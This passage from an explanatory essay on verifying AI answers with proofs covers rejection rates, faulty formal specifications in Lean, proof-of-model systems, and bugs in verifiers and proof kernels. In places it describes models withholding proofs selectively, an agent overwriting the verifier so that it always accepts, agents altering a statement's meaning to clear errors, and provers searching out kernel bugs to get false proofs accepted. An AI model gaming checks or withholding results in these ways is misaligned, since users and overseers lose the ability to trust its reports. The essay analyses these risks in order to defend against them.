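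Only 3% of the rejected answers from the model trained with Transcript Learning are wrong (π = 3%). Even if the second attempt corrected all of these, Alice would end up with fewer right answers if it also spoiled more than about 3% of the right ones. In an experiment with 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer gained only eight right answers, which was not statistically significant. A sound verifier avoids this problem if Alice replaces y₀ only with an answer that the verifier accepts.

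The benefit of repeated attempts depends on Alice's question. Let q be the probability that one attempt produces a right answer with a valid proof. If q is 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. If q is zero, every attempt will fail. Alice also gains nothing by asking again if the model runs without randomness, because it will give the same reply.

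A model's Verifiability, β, doesn't show whether repeated attempts will help. A model with a β of 60% might succeed 60% of the time on every question, in which case five attempts would raise its success rate to about 99%. It might also always succeed on 60% of questions and never on the rest, and then its success rate would stay at 60% however many attempts it made.

Real models are somewhere in between. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. So after several rejections, Alice's question is more likely to be one that this model can't prove, and she should expect less from each further attempt.

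Switching to another model may not help Alice as much as she hopes, because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from a different company, each solved the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. All 175 systems that had attempted a benchmark of 500 real software faults failed to solve the same 26. A more capable model, better tools or an expert's advice may then help her more than many extra attempts.

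### A model that withholds its proofs

Soundness does not require a model to be useful. A model that answers every question with nonsense has low Verifiability, but it breaks neither soundness nor completeness. The same applies to a model that could prove its answer but doesn't because of its training or its developer's intentions. Alice sees a rejection in either case, so she can't tell whether the model could have proved its answer.

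A model could also withhold proofs selectively. Suppose a bridge manufacturer supplies a model that an engineer uses to check whether designs can carry a certain load. The model proves "yes" whenever that is the right answer, but sends an invalid proof whenever the right answer is "no". Every answer the verifier accepts is still right, but the engineer never receives a valid proof that a design is unsafe. If she goes ahead with a design unless someone proves it unsafe, the missing proofs can lead her to build a dangerous bridge. She avoids this risk if she goes ahead only after the verifier has accepted a "yes", though missing proofs can still delay her.

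A user has to decide in advance what to do if no proof arrives, and choose an option that is safe even if the worst answer is true. There isn't always a safe option. A doctor who must treat a patient within the hour can't wait for a proof, and doing nothing may be as dangerous as acting on a wrong answer.

A test of Verifiability can reveal that a model often gives no proof. Like an accuracy test, though, it will almost certainly miss a failure that affects only one question in a million.

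Alice can take y₀ to a competitor's model and ask it for a proof, a remedy that users of an ordinary model lack. This works because soundness covers every prover. She needs only one prover to supply the proof, and she doesn't have to know which provers are honest. If ten models each try once to prove the same wrong answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 10s.

### Models that abstain when unsure

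Some systems *abstain*, or decline to answer, when their confidence is below a chosen threshold. To Alice, this can look much like a verifier rejecting some answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions and is right on 99.9% of those. On average, its answers are about as reliable as the accepted answers of the good model at the start of this section, which had a β of 0.8 and a verifier with s = 0.01.

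If Alice asks a question that the abstaining model gets wrong with high confidence, it may give her the wrong answer every time, whereas the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time. Developers also need questions with known answers to choose the confidence threshold, and that threshold may stop working when the questions change, while the verifier's limit still holds.

An abstaining model needs no verifier, so it can answer questions for which nobody knows how to write a verifier. It can also give answers it can't prove. A user who accepted only proved answers from the GCD model trained with Transcript Learning would get no answer 39.7% of the time, although the model was wrong on only 1.2% of input pairs.

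Rejecting correct answers can make a system less useful. In an example from Iyengar, an AI agent repairs software faults and a learned verifier checks its repairs. With one attempt per fault, the agent repaired 32.5% of the faults. This fell to 25.1% when the system discarded every repair the verifier scored below 0.5, because some of the discarded repairs were successful and the system had nothing to replace them with.

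Alice doesn't have to discard a rejected answer, as long as she treats it as unproved. Suppose a right answer is worth one unit to her, a wrong one costs c units, and having no answer is worth nothing. She gains on average by using the answer if it is right with probability greater than

c/(1 + c).

Alice should rely less on rejected answers from a model that is better at proving its right answers. Suppose she has a rejected answer from the model trained with Transcript Learning and knows only that 97% of such answers are right. The answer is worth using as long as the harm from a mistake is less than about 32 times the benefit of a right answer. For the model trained with annotations, 65% of rejected answers are right, so the limit is only about 1.9 times.

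## What counts as correct, and what that leaves out

Someone first has to write a *specification*, the formal statement of which outputs count as correct. A sound verifier rarely accepts an output that violates the specification. When it accepts 42, Bob learns only that 42 is correct according to the specification.

Suppose Bob asked how many nonzero whole numbers have a square below 450. Since 21² is 441 and 22² is 484, the answer is 42 if negative numbers count and 21 if they don't. If Bob's teacher means only positive numbers but the specification allows negative ones, the verifier accepts 42 and rejects 21, and Bob loses the mark even though the verifier worked as designed.

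Amit and colleagues state their results for a verifier V already shown to be a verifier for the ground truth F*. If V enforces a slightly different function, F′, the same results hold for F′ instead. On a question where the two functions differ, s no longer protects the user, because an honest prover for F′ gets the wrong answer accepted every time. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the problem, because a model that has learned F′ perfectly can have a Verifiability of 100%.

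Someone who can't check an answer may still be able to check the specification. Few people could find the greatest common divisor of two 100-digit numbers by hand, but most can understand "the largest whole number that divides both". This is harder for Bob because specifications are written in a formal language, where a small difference in wording can change which answer is correct.

### Errors in translating mathematics

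Much of the evidence on faulty specifications comes from Lean. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means the same as the sentence a mathematician wrote.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 198 compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed statements. Two language models judged 131 of these faithful to the original. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 and, by majority, judged 54 wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook statements.

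When agents had access to Lean's error messages, the share of translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted rose by only 27. An agent can get rid of an error message by changing the meaning of the statement.

One of the 54 errors shows how hard these mistakes are to spot. In the original statement, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, every matrix has an "inverse", which is defined as zero when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false, although it looks almost identical to the original. Three human reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

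Newer models make far fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 95% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of these, but two other AI systems reviewed the rejected translations more closely and found errors in only four. The true number may be higher because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, which could have reduced their errors.

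A translation can also be true but trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as all the others. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.) One faulty translation reduces this to the claim that for every point there is one at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself. Another does not exclude the empty set, so it is false. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning.

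### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

If a conjecture's formal translation is a false statement, it wastes the prover's time but doesn't mislead the user, because nobody can prove it. Mistranslations that are easier to prove than the original are more worrying, and they are more common among proved statements than among statements in general. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 formal conjectures contain a mistake that makes them easy, and a model proves 90% of those but only 5% of the faithful ones. It proves 27 faulty statements and about 48 faithful ones, so more than a third of its proofs are of the wrong statement, although only 3% of the conjectures were faulty.

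*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to correct 291 faulty statements. An audit of 100 statements in a fixed test set found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were different problems that were at least as hard, and four could not be proved as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a valid proof of them might not establish the original claim.

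The 3% in the calculation above is therefore realistic, but the other figures vary with the problems. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI agent had translated into Lean. The best model on the full set resolved 147. Adamczewski thinks some of the 492 translations are probably faulty, and that those are likely to be easier to resolve. However, people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no faulty translations. Statements about whole numbers are relatively safe to translate because they need few specialised definitions.

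#### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion thread for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was right.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, confirmed that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had posed two versions of the question. Aristotle solved the one that appeared in two little-known problem collections in 1997, and the solution was short and easy. A harder version appeared in a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, and the proof appears to establish nothing about it. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly.

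The Lean statement also included an unintended extra assumption, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, this did no harm because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The news that AI had solved an Erdős problem was therefore true of one version of the problem. Comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text would not have revealed the mismatch, because the 1997 text also differed from the earlier paper.

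#### Partial and ambiguous results

Similar doubts arise about the nine formal statements related to Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus proved or disproved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven separate problems behind these statements, and only four that the system unambiguously resolved. Another problem depended on the meaning of "density", a measure of what share of the whole numbers a set contains. The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, and the claim remains open under a third. A user who saw only "accept" would not know which definition the verifier had used.

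*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) records that an AI system answered a strengthened version of Erdős problem 728, because the original wording is ambiguous. In *h1* (2026), two of eight reported results prove conjectures whose formal statements had to be corrected first.

Vaught's conjecture, an example from logic, is that the number of countable models of a theory (essentially different structures that satisfy its axioms) is either countable or as large as the number of real numbers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped it from a benchmark because the formal version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which is that there are no sizes between those two. Anyone who assumes that hypothesis can prove the formal statement without learning anything about models.

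### Weak specifications for programs

Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement. If we add that the output must be as long as the input, a program that returns a list of zeros still passes. We have to require that each number appear as often in the output as in the input, and then only the sorted list is correct.

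Real collections of verified programs contain mistakes too. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared programs with their formal specifications and with descriptions in ordinary language, and found six incorrect programs among 50 that people had written and formally verified.

The risk is greater if the model writes its own specification, because a weak one is easier to satisfy. A company could advertise that its model proves 99% of its programs correct even though most of the specifications require very little. The verifier's guarantee is useful only if someone other than the prover chooses the specification.

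### Ways to check a specification

Fixing the statement before anyone looks for a proof removes one opportunity to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement they supplied. Bloom also reviewed each statement that an AI system had translated for their benchmark. For its announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used a formal statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical adaptations. Anyone could see from this statement that the proof covers only the version of the problem with an outside force, which is two of the four alternatives in the official prize question.

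Human review works best when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. But the audit found 14 faulty statements in a collection that experts had already reviewed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70–75% of a set of difficult cases. Bob can't do this kind of review himself, so he has to rely on someone else's.

Bob could test the specification, though, on a question he can answer. He knows his teacher would say that three positive numbers (1, 2 and 3) have a square below 10. If the verifier rejects the answer 3 and accepts 6, Bob has found the misunderstanding without solving the original question or reading any formal language. *Formal Conjectures* uses the same idea on a large scale. More than a third of its statements are simple tests and supporting facts, which ought to be provable if the definitions are right. The maintainers also run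 AI provers on the whole collection and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, most of which expose faulty statements rather than solve the intended problems.

A third method is to translate the question twice and prove that the two versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues also check that each proof uses the statement it starts from, because any two true theorems imply each other, and one can prove the second directly while ignoring the first. They found such proofs for 113 of the 183 pairs of translations they tested, all of which their judges had accepted. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, since the search for a proof was limited.

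An equivalence proof reveals a mistake that only one translator made. But if both assumed that "whole number" includes negative numbers, their statements would be equivalent and both would be wrong for Bob's exam.

### When several answers are correct

For many tasks, a specification allows more than one acceptable output. Suppose a clinic is scheduling nurses for three days. Ana costs £100 a day, Ben £150, and Carol, an agency nurse, £400. The specification requires that exactly one of them works each day and that nobody works two days in a row.

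There are 12 valid schedules (three choices for the first day and two for each day after that). The cheapest is Ana, Ben, Ana, which costs £350. Carol, Ben, Carol is equally valid but costs £950. Completeness covers every fully correct output, so the verifier must not reject the expensive schedule. A model that always suggests it has a Verifiability of 100%.

The model might do this by accident, or because its supplier also owns Carol's agency. The verifier certifies that the schedule follows the rules, but not that it is the best one or that the model chose it in the clinic's interest.

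The clinic can add a price limit to the specification. With a limit of £400, only two schedules remain (Ana–Ben–Ana and Ben–Ana–Ben). The clinic can also ask for a proof that no valid schedule is cheaper. Such a proof is simple here. Ana can work at most two of the three days, and anyone else costs at least £150, so the total can't be below £100 + £100 + £150 = £350.

For a hospital with hundreds of nurses, proving that no cheaper schedule exists may be far harder than finding a good schedule. The hospital could instead lower its price limit until the model stops finding valid schedules. This usually saves money, but as with any rejection, the model's failure doesn't show that no cheaper schedule exists.

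Even the cheapest schedule may be a bad choice. Perhaps Ana has asked for fewer shifts, or patients prefer to see the same nurse twice. The manager can add these conditions, but only after thinking of them.

### Can specifications cover the physical world?

Some researchers want to extend this approach from schedules to almost everything a powerful AI system might do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that other approaches, such as testing, can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems.

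Under the proposal, a safety specification only has to rule out unacceptable effects, not describe everything people want. For example, a system that designs bridges could have a rule that no bridge collapses under a given load, but no rule about which bridge is the most beautiful.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that we shouldn't expect strong proofs about what an AI system will do in the physical world. We have only rough models of complicated things such as the human body, and we can't measure their current state precisely enough. The GCD verifier avoids this difficulty because whole numbers are defined mathematically, so nobody has to measure them.

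The disagreement is partly about how much a proof based on an approximate model is worth. Engineers use approximate models to design bridges, and they add a safety margin for what the models leave out. This works because they have tested the models for a long time and know roughly how far off the predictions can be. Nobody has a comparable model of how a million people will react to an AI system's advice, so a proof about those reactions would depend almost entirely on untested assumptions.

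The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow systems in well-understood settings. Mathematics gives reason for caution about anything wider. Mathematicians define all their terms, yet at least 14 out of 100 statements in a reviewed collection were faulty. A specification for "no serious harm to people" would contain many more terms that people understand differently.

### Proving which model gave the answer

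Some proofs about language models use a specification that doesn't cover whether the answer is right. A customer who pays for a large model receives only text, and can't tell whether the company used a cheaper model or cut the reply short. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a system that lets the company prove which model it ran.

The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the model's parameters so that the company can't change them later. For each reply, it proves that this exact model produced this exact text from the customer's prompt and an agreed source of randomness. The proof applies the sum-check protocol, which Veronica used to check a count, to the enormous number of calculations inside the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false proof has at most about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing.

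For a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), producing the proof costs about six cents and takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, more than 40 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

The ground truth for this verifier is whatever the model outputs. If the model outputs 51 as the GCD of 212 and 159, the company can produce a valid proof that it did, and Sable's check will pass even though the answer is wrong. Veronica would reject that answer whichever model gave it.

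The proof also covers a modified version of the model rather than the original. Language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware, so running the same model twice may give different text. Solberg replaced it with exact whole-number arithmetic. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the new version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The differences often don't affect the final answer. For two other models, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within two percentage points of the originals. Anthropic's system FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, can also hide the model's parameters from the customer, but by default it proves only one token at a time.

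Proofs of this kind are useful alongside a proven accuracy figure. If the owner proves that a committed model is right 99.9% of the time, and later proves that the same model answered Bob, the owner can't have tested one model and used another for him. But if the model always gets Bob's question wrong, his answer will be wrong even though both proofs are valid.

### Right answers without understanding

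Suppose the specification is right and the verifier accepts Bob's answer. He now knows the answer to that question, but he still doesn't know how to solve the next one, and he has to take an exam without the model.

Some proofs also help people understand why an answer is correct. Paul's multipliers, for instance, show why no common divisor can be larger than the one he claimed. But a proof can pass verification without doing this. After 20 rounds of the graph protocol, Veronica has excellent evidence that two graphs are not isomorphic, but she may not know how they differ. Someone who notices that one graph is in one piece and the other in two knows a reason they aren't isomorphic, and can look for the same difference in other graphs.

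Mathematicians have been arguing about this since AI systems began to solve famous problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems. According to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026), they object that AI companies treat solved problems as a measure of success, while mathematicians see solving a problem only as a means to understanding and a proxy for it.

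The signatories say that solving a famous problem used to produce new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas until students could learn them, which sometimes took decades. If AI systems produce verdicts of "true" or "false" much faster than people can absorb the arguments, this process may break down. The signatories also worry about how young mathematicians will learn, since students develop their abilities by working on problems themselves.

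*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, begins with a story about learning from a failed attempt. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove the theorem, so a verifier would have had nothing to accept, but he had discovered a general pattern.

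In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the AI systems. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though its proof is spread over thousands of pages and no single person can fully absorb it. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

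Both sides value understanding, but they disagree about whether it will follow once a machine has found the answer. It followed quickly for Erdős problem 124. By the day Nguyễn started the thread, someone had already written a short explanation of Aristotle's proof, and Bloom invited people to read it and judge how hard the problem had been. But that proof was easy, so we can't infer much from it about proofs that take experts months to read.

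The verifier returns the same verdict for every valid proof, so it can't show how the proofs differ. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark six times, and Lean accepted all six disproofs. The researchers had to read them to find that they seemed to contain three different arguments.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. An engineer who needs one number for a bridge may be satisfied with a proved answer. If she later wants to know which part of the design to change, she needs the reason behind the number, and the specification would have to require that separately. A good explanation is much harder to define formally than a correct number.

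## What could make a sound verifier fail in practice

An engineer who only needs one proved number still has to trust the program that checked the proof. Soundness is a theorem about an algorithm, while she relies on a particular piece of software running on a particular computer. The theorem protects her only if five things are true:

- The soundness proof contains no mistake. Otherwise the verifier may accept some wrong answers every time, whatever value its designers state for s.
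- The code does what the algorithm describes. Otherwise the proof is about a different program.
- The prover can't predict the verifier's random choices. A prover that knows the coin tosses in the graph protocol passes every round with a false claim.
- The verifier checks the question that the user asked. Suppose Bob wants the GCD of 212 and 195, but a typing error turns 195 into 159. The verifier correctly accepts 53, although the answer to Bob's question is 1.
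- The model can't alter the verifier. An AI agent that can edit files on the same computer could replace the program with one that always prints "accept".

Amit and colleagues assume that a person has proved the verifier sound by analysing its specification, and they note that soundness requires the prover not to know the queries in advance. The GCD verifier makes no random choices, so predictable randomness is not a problem for it. But deployed proof systems have accepted false statements because they derived their random choices predictably.

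Let δ be the probability that at least one of the five assumptions is false. Before Alice asks her question, her chance of getting a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is at most s + δ. If s is one in eight million and δ is one in 1,000, almost all of the risk comes from δ. Repeating the protocol reduces s but doesn't fix a bug, which is still there in the second run.

### A minus sign in the GCD check

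The GCD check shows how small a gap can be. The version described earlier requires y to be positive, but the version in the paper by Amit and colleagues has no such condition. Suppose Paul claims that the GCD of 212 and 159 is −53, and sends the multipliers −1 and 1. Then

−1 × 212 + 1 × 159 = −53,

and −53 divides both numbers (−4 times and −3 times). Without the condition, Veronica accepts, although the right answer is 53.

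The paper's soundness argument relies on the claim that any combination of x₀ and x₁ that divides both numbers is their GCD, which is true only of positive combinations. In general, a y that passes the other tests divides the GCD and is also a multiple of it, so it must be either the GCD or its negative. The check therefore accepts exactly one wrong output for every pair of numbers, and a prover can get it accepted every time. Requiring y to be positive fixes this.

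A model could output the wrong answer −53, because every number in the experiments starts with a plus or minus sign. Zhao and Kang also give the check without a condition on the sign. The README that Paradise and the other researchers published with their code explains how to generate the data and train the models, but it doesn't mention a rule about the output's sign, so it doesn't show whether the code rejects −53.

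The gap probably didn't affect the reported results. The recorded proofs came from Euclid's algorithm, which gives a positive divisor, and the researchers say they counted only runs with the correct GCD. But RLVF reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. If the code had this gap and a model printed −53 with a valid pair of multipliers during training, RLVF would make the model more likely to do it again.

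### When the code does different arithmetic

Even with the sign condition, a programmer can introduce a mistake. Many programming languages store a whole number in a fixed amount of memory and drop whatever doesn't fit. Suppose Veronica's program uses one byte for each number, so it keeps only remainders modulo 256. Both 212 and 159 fit. Paul falsely claims that their GCD is 1 and sends 29 and −29. The true sum is

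29 × 212 − 29 × 159 = 1,537.

This is 6 × 256 + 1, so the program gets 1 and accepts the claim. The soundness proof is correct, but it assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. A program that uses eight bytes for each number has the same problem, although Paul needs much longer multipliers.

Lean had a mismatch of this general kind. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for extracting part of a text, whose compiled version could give a different result from the definition Lean uses in proofs. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows, so Lean accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company found the problem while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next version.

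### Bugs around verified programs

How often do such problems occur in software that somebody has formally verified? Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each one keeps copies of the same data on several computers. Each has a core with a machine-checked proof, and ordinary code that connects the core to the network and the disk. The researchers found 16 bugs:

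| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 11 | The program deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A test repeated a condition that the program had just checked, so it could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

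The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered.

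The bug in the verification tool matters most for someone who sees only a verdict. IronFleet's build tool read the error count from the verifier's output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed the number of errors found so far, then a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the first message, so when the prover crashed, it reported any program as correct, even one that asserted an obvious falsehood. The downloadable copy of IronFleet also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Fonseca and colleagues fixed the build tool by making it check for the crash message first.

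A more recent case follows the same pattern. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. A later search for bugs, reported on kirancodes.me, found two, both outside the proved code, according to a commenter who quotes the post's conclusion in the discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). One came from a missing specification and the other from Lean's runtime, which is C++ code that the proofs assume to be correct.

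### False theorems that Lean accepted

Proof assistants such as Lean limit the amount of code that users have to trust. People, search programs and AI models can construct a proof by any method, but a small program called the *kernel* checks each step of the finished proof. Mistakes in the other software don't matter as long as the kernel checks the result, but a mistake in the kernel can cause it to accept an invalid proof. In the summer of 2026, people found several such mistakes.

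The release notes for version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026), dated July 22, describe a bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. Users who checked proofs separately with Comparator were safe.

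Comparator didn't help with the next bug. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Kumar's disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" on July 28 and reported it, and the developers issued a correction an hour later.

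Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* records that the false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. According to the notes for Lean version 4.32.2 (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug but had a different one, and Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both.

The developers then fixed more soundness bugs. In one case, nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean, though the developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. The overview in later Lean release notes distinguishes bugs that require a malicious program in the same process from bugs that also affect Comparator unless the user also runs an external checker.

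Machine Logic points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so the Lean bugs don't show that Lean is unusually unreliable. An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident, because the false proofs relied on odd constructions. A model trained to get proofs accepted is more likely to find one, because it may try millions of constructions and training reinforces the ones that work. The same kind of search can also find bugs before a model exploits them, and at least three of the discoveries described here involved AI.

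### Second checkers and deliberate mistakes

Suppose two checkers each have a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a certain false proof. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for accidental errors, but not when a prover searches for a proof that both will accept, as Kumar's disproof shows. The checkers can also share a mistake if their programmers worked from the same design. A second checker still helps, because a dishonest prover has to find a weakness in each one and exploit both in a single proof before anyone repairs either.

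A user can also keep a proof and check it again later. De Moura lists among Lean's features that people can export proofs and check them independently. When the developers correct a bug in a kernel, anyone can run the new version on old proofs. A proof that no longer passes may have depended on the bug.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of testing the verifier on claims it should reject. A program that asserts a falsehood would have exposed IronFleet's faulty build tool immediately. Tests of this kind detected both that tool and the incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend designing verification tools to treat any crash as a failure. Bob could test a GCD verifier by submitting −53 as the GCD of 212 and 159, but he would first have to think of trying a negative number.

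### Soundness proofs that a computer has checked

A proof assistant can check the soundness proof itself. To prove their statement about common divisors in Lean, Amit and colleagues would have had to add that the combination must be positive.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) applies this idea to a much more complicated verifier, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The GKR protocol (named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) proves that the output of a layered calculation is correct. It uses a sum-check to turn a claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before, and repeats this with one sum-check per layer until the only remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

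Kim uses the protocol for a *sparse Merkle tree*, which summarises a large set of records in one short code, the root. To show that a record belongs to the set, a prover supplies a path, which is a list of intermediate codes connecting the record to the root. A formula called a hash function combines the codes at each step.

Suppose the calculation has 2ᵃ outputs and layer i reads 2^bᵢ values. Kim proved that the verifier accepts an invalid path with probability at most

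(a + Σ(8bᵢ + 1))/N,

where N is the number of values from which the verifier draws its random challenges. For 100 layers that each read about a million values (bᵢ = 20), and about 1,000 outputs (a = 10), the top of the fraction is 16,110. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion. If the challenges came from the same range, the limit would be only about one in 130,000. Kim therefore also proved the bound for challenges from a larger number system, whose size is the fourth power of that prime. The limit is then less than one in 10³³.

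Isabelle checked only some of the steps behind this result:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A false output claim rarely survives the chain of layers | Isabelle |
| This bound applies to the exact polynomial that the verifier evaluates | Proof on paper |
| For correctly encoded paths, the checks accept exactly the valid ones | Isabelle, in a model that doesn't include the details of the hash calculations |
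| Every input that passes the checks contains a valid path, even if the prover encoded it dishonestly | Proof on paper, using facts checked in Isabelle |
| The verifier almost always rejects a claim that has no valid path | Isabelle, for one number system |
| The verifier almost always rejects any particular invalid path | Proof on paper |
| Nobody can find valid paths for two different records in the same place | Assumption |

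A path contains much more information than a root, so almost any root probably has some valid path for almost any record, even if nobody can find it. Very few false claims therefore have no valid path, and the theorem that Isabelle checked covers only those. Users need the stronger statement about the particular path they receive. Kim proved that statement on paper.

AI systems wrote both the paper proofs and the Isabelle code under Kim's direction. This matters little for the steps Isabelle checked, but readers have to examine the others themselves. The bounds also assume that the verifier draws its challenges uniformly and independently during a live exchange.

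Kim observes that if the designer of a calculation leaves out a necessary check, the protocol proves a weaker statement than intended, with probability one. The missing sign condition weakened the GCD check in the same way. To prevent such omissions, a Lean library that Kim describes for the GordieHowe proof system proves that each compiled calculation in its applications enforces the intended checks. Such proofs reduce the risk that the code differs from the theorem, but they still depend on Lean's kernel and on a correct specification.

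### When someone else runs the verifier

In the example by Amit and colleagues, Alice runs the verifier herself. Suppose instead that the company that supplies the model also runs the verifier, and shows her only the word "accept". Soundness would protect the company from its own model, but Alice would have to trust the company. It may not have run the verifier at all, may have run it on a different question, or may have tried a million times and shown her the one success. Even an honest company could have a bug like IronFleet's, which displays success after a crash.

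If the proof is a certificate, a user can ask the company for it. For the GCD of 212 and 159, the company sends 1 and −1 along with its answer, and she can check the answer with a calculator. For a Lean proof, she can choose which checkers to run and compare the proved statement with her question.

The record of an interactive proof may be worthless to someone who did not take part in it. Suppose a company sends out a record of 20 rounds of the graph protocol, in which the prover identified the right graph every time. The company could have tossed the coins itself and written down the right answers without a prover. The protocol convinces only the person who tossed the coins and kept them secret, and anyone who trusts that person.

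Bob's school could run the verifier for all its students, so he wouldn't have to run it on his own computer. He would then rely on the school's staff and equipment, but he still wouldn't have to trust the model or the company that made it. Several schools could check the same certificate, and if one of them rejected it, they would know something was wrong with either the proof or one of their programs.

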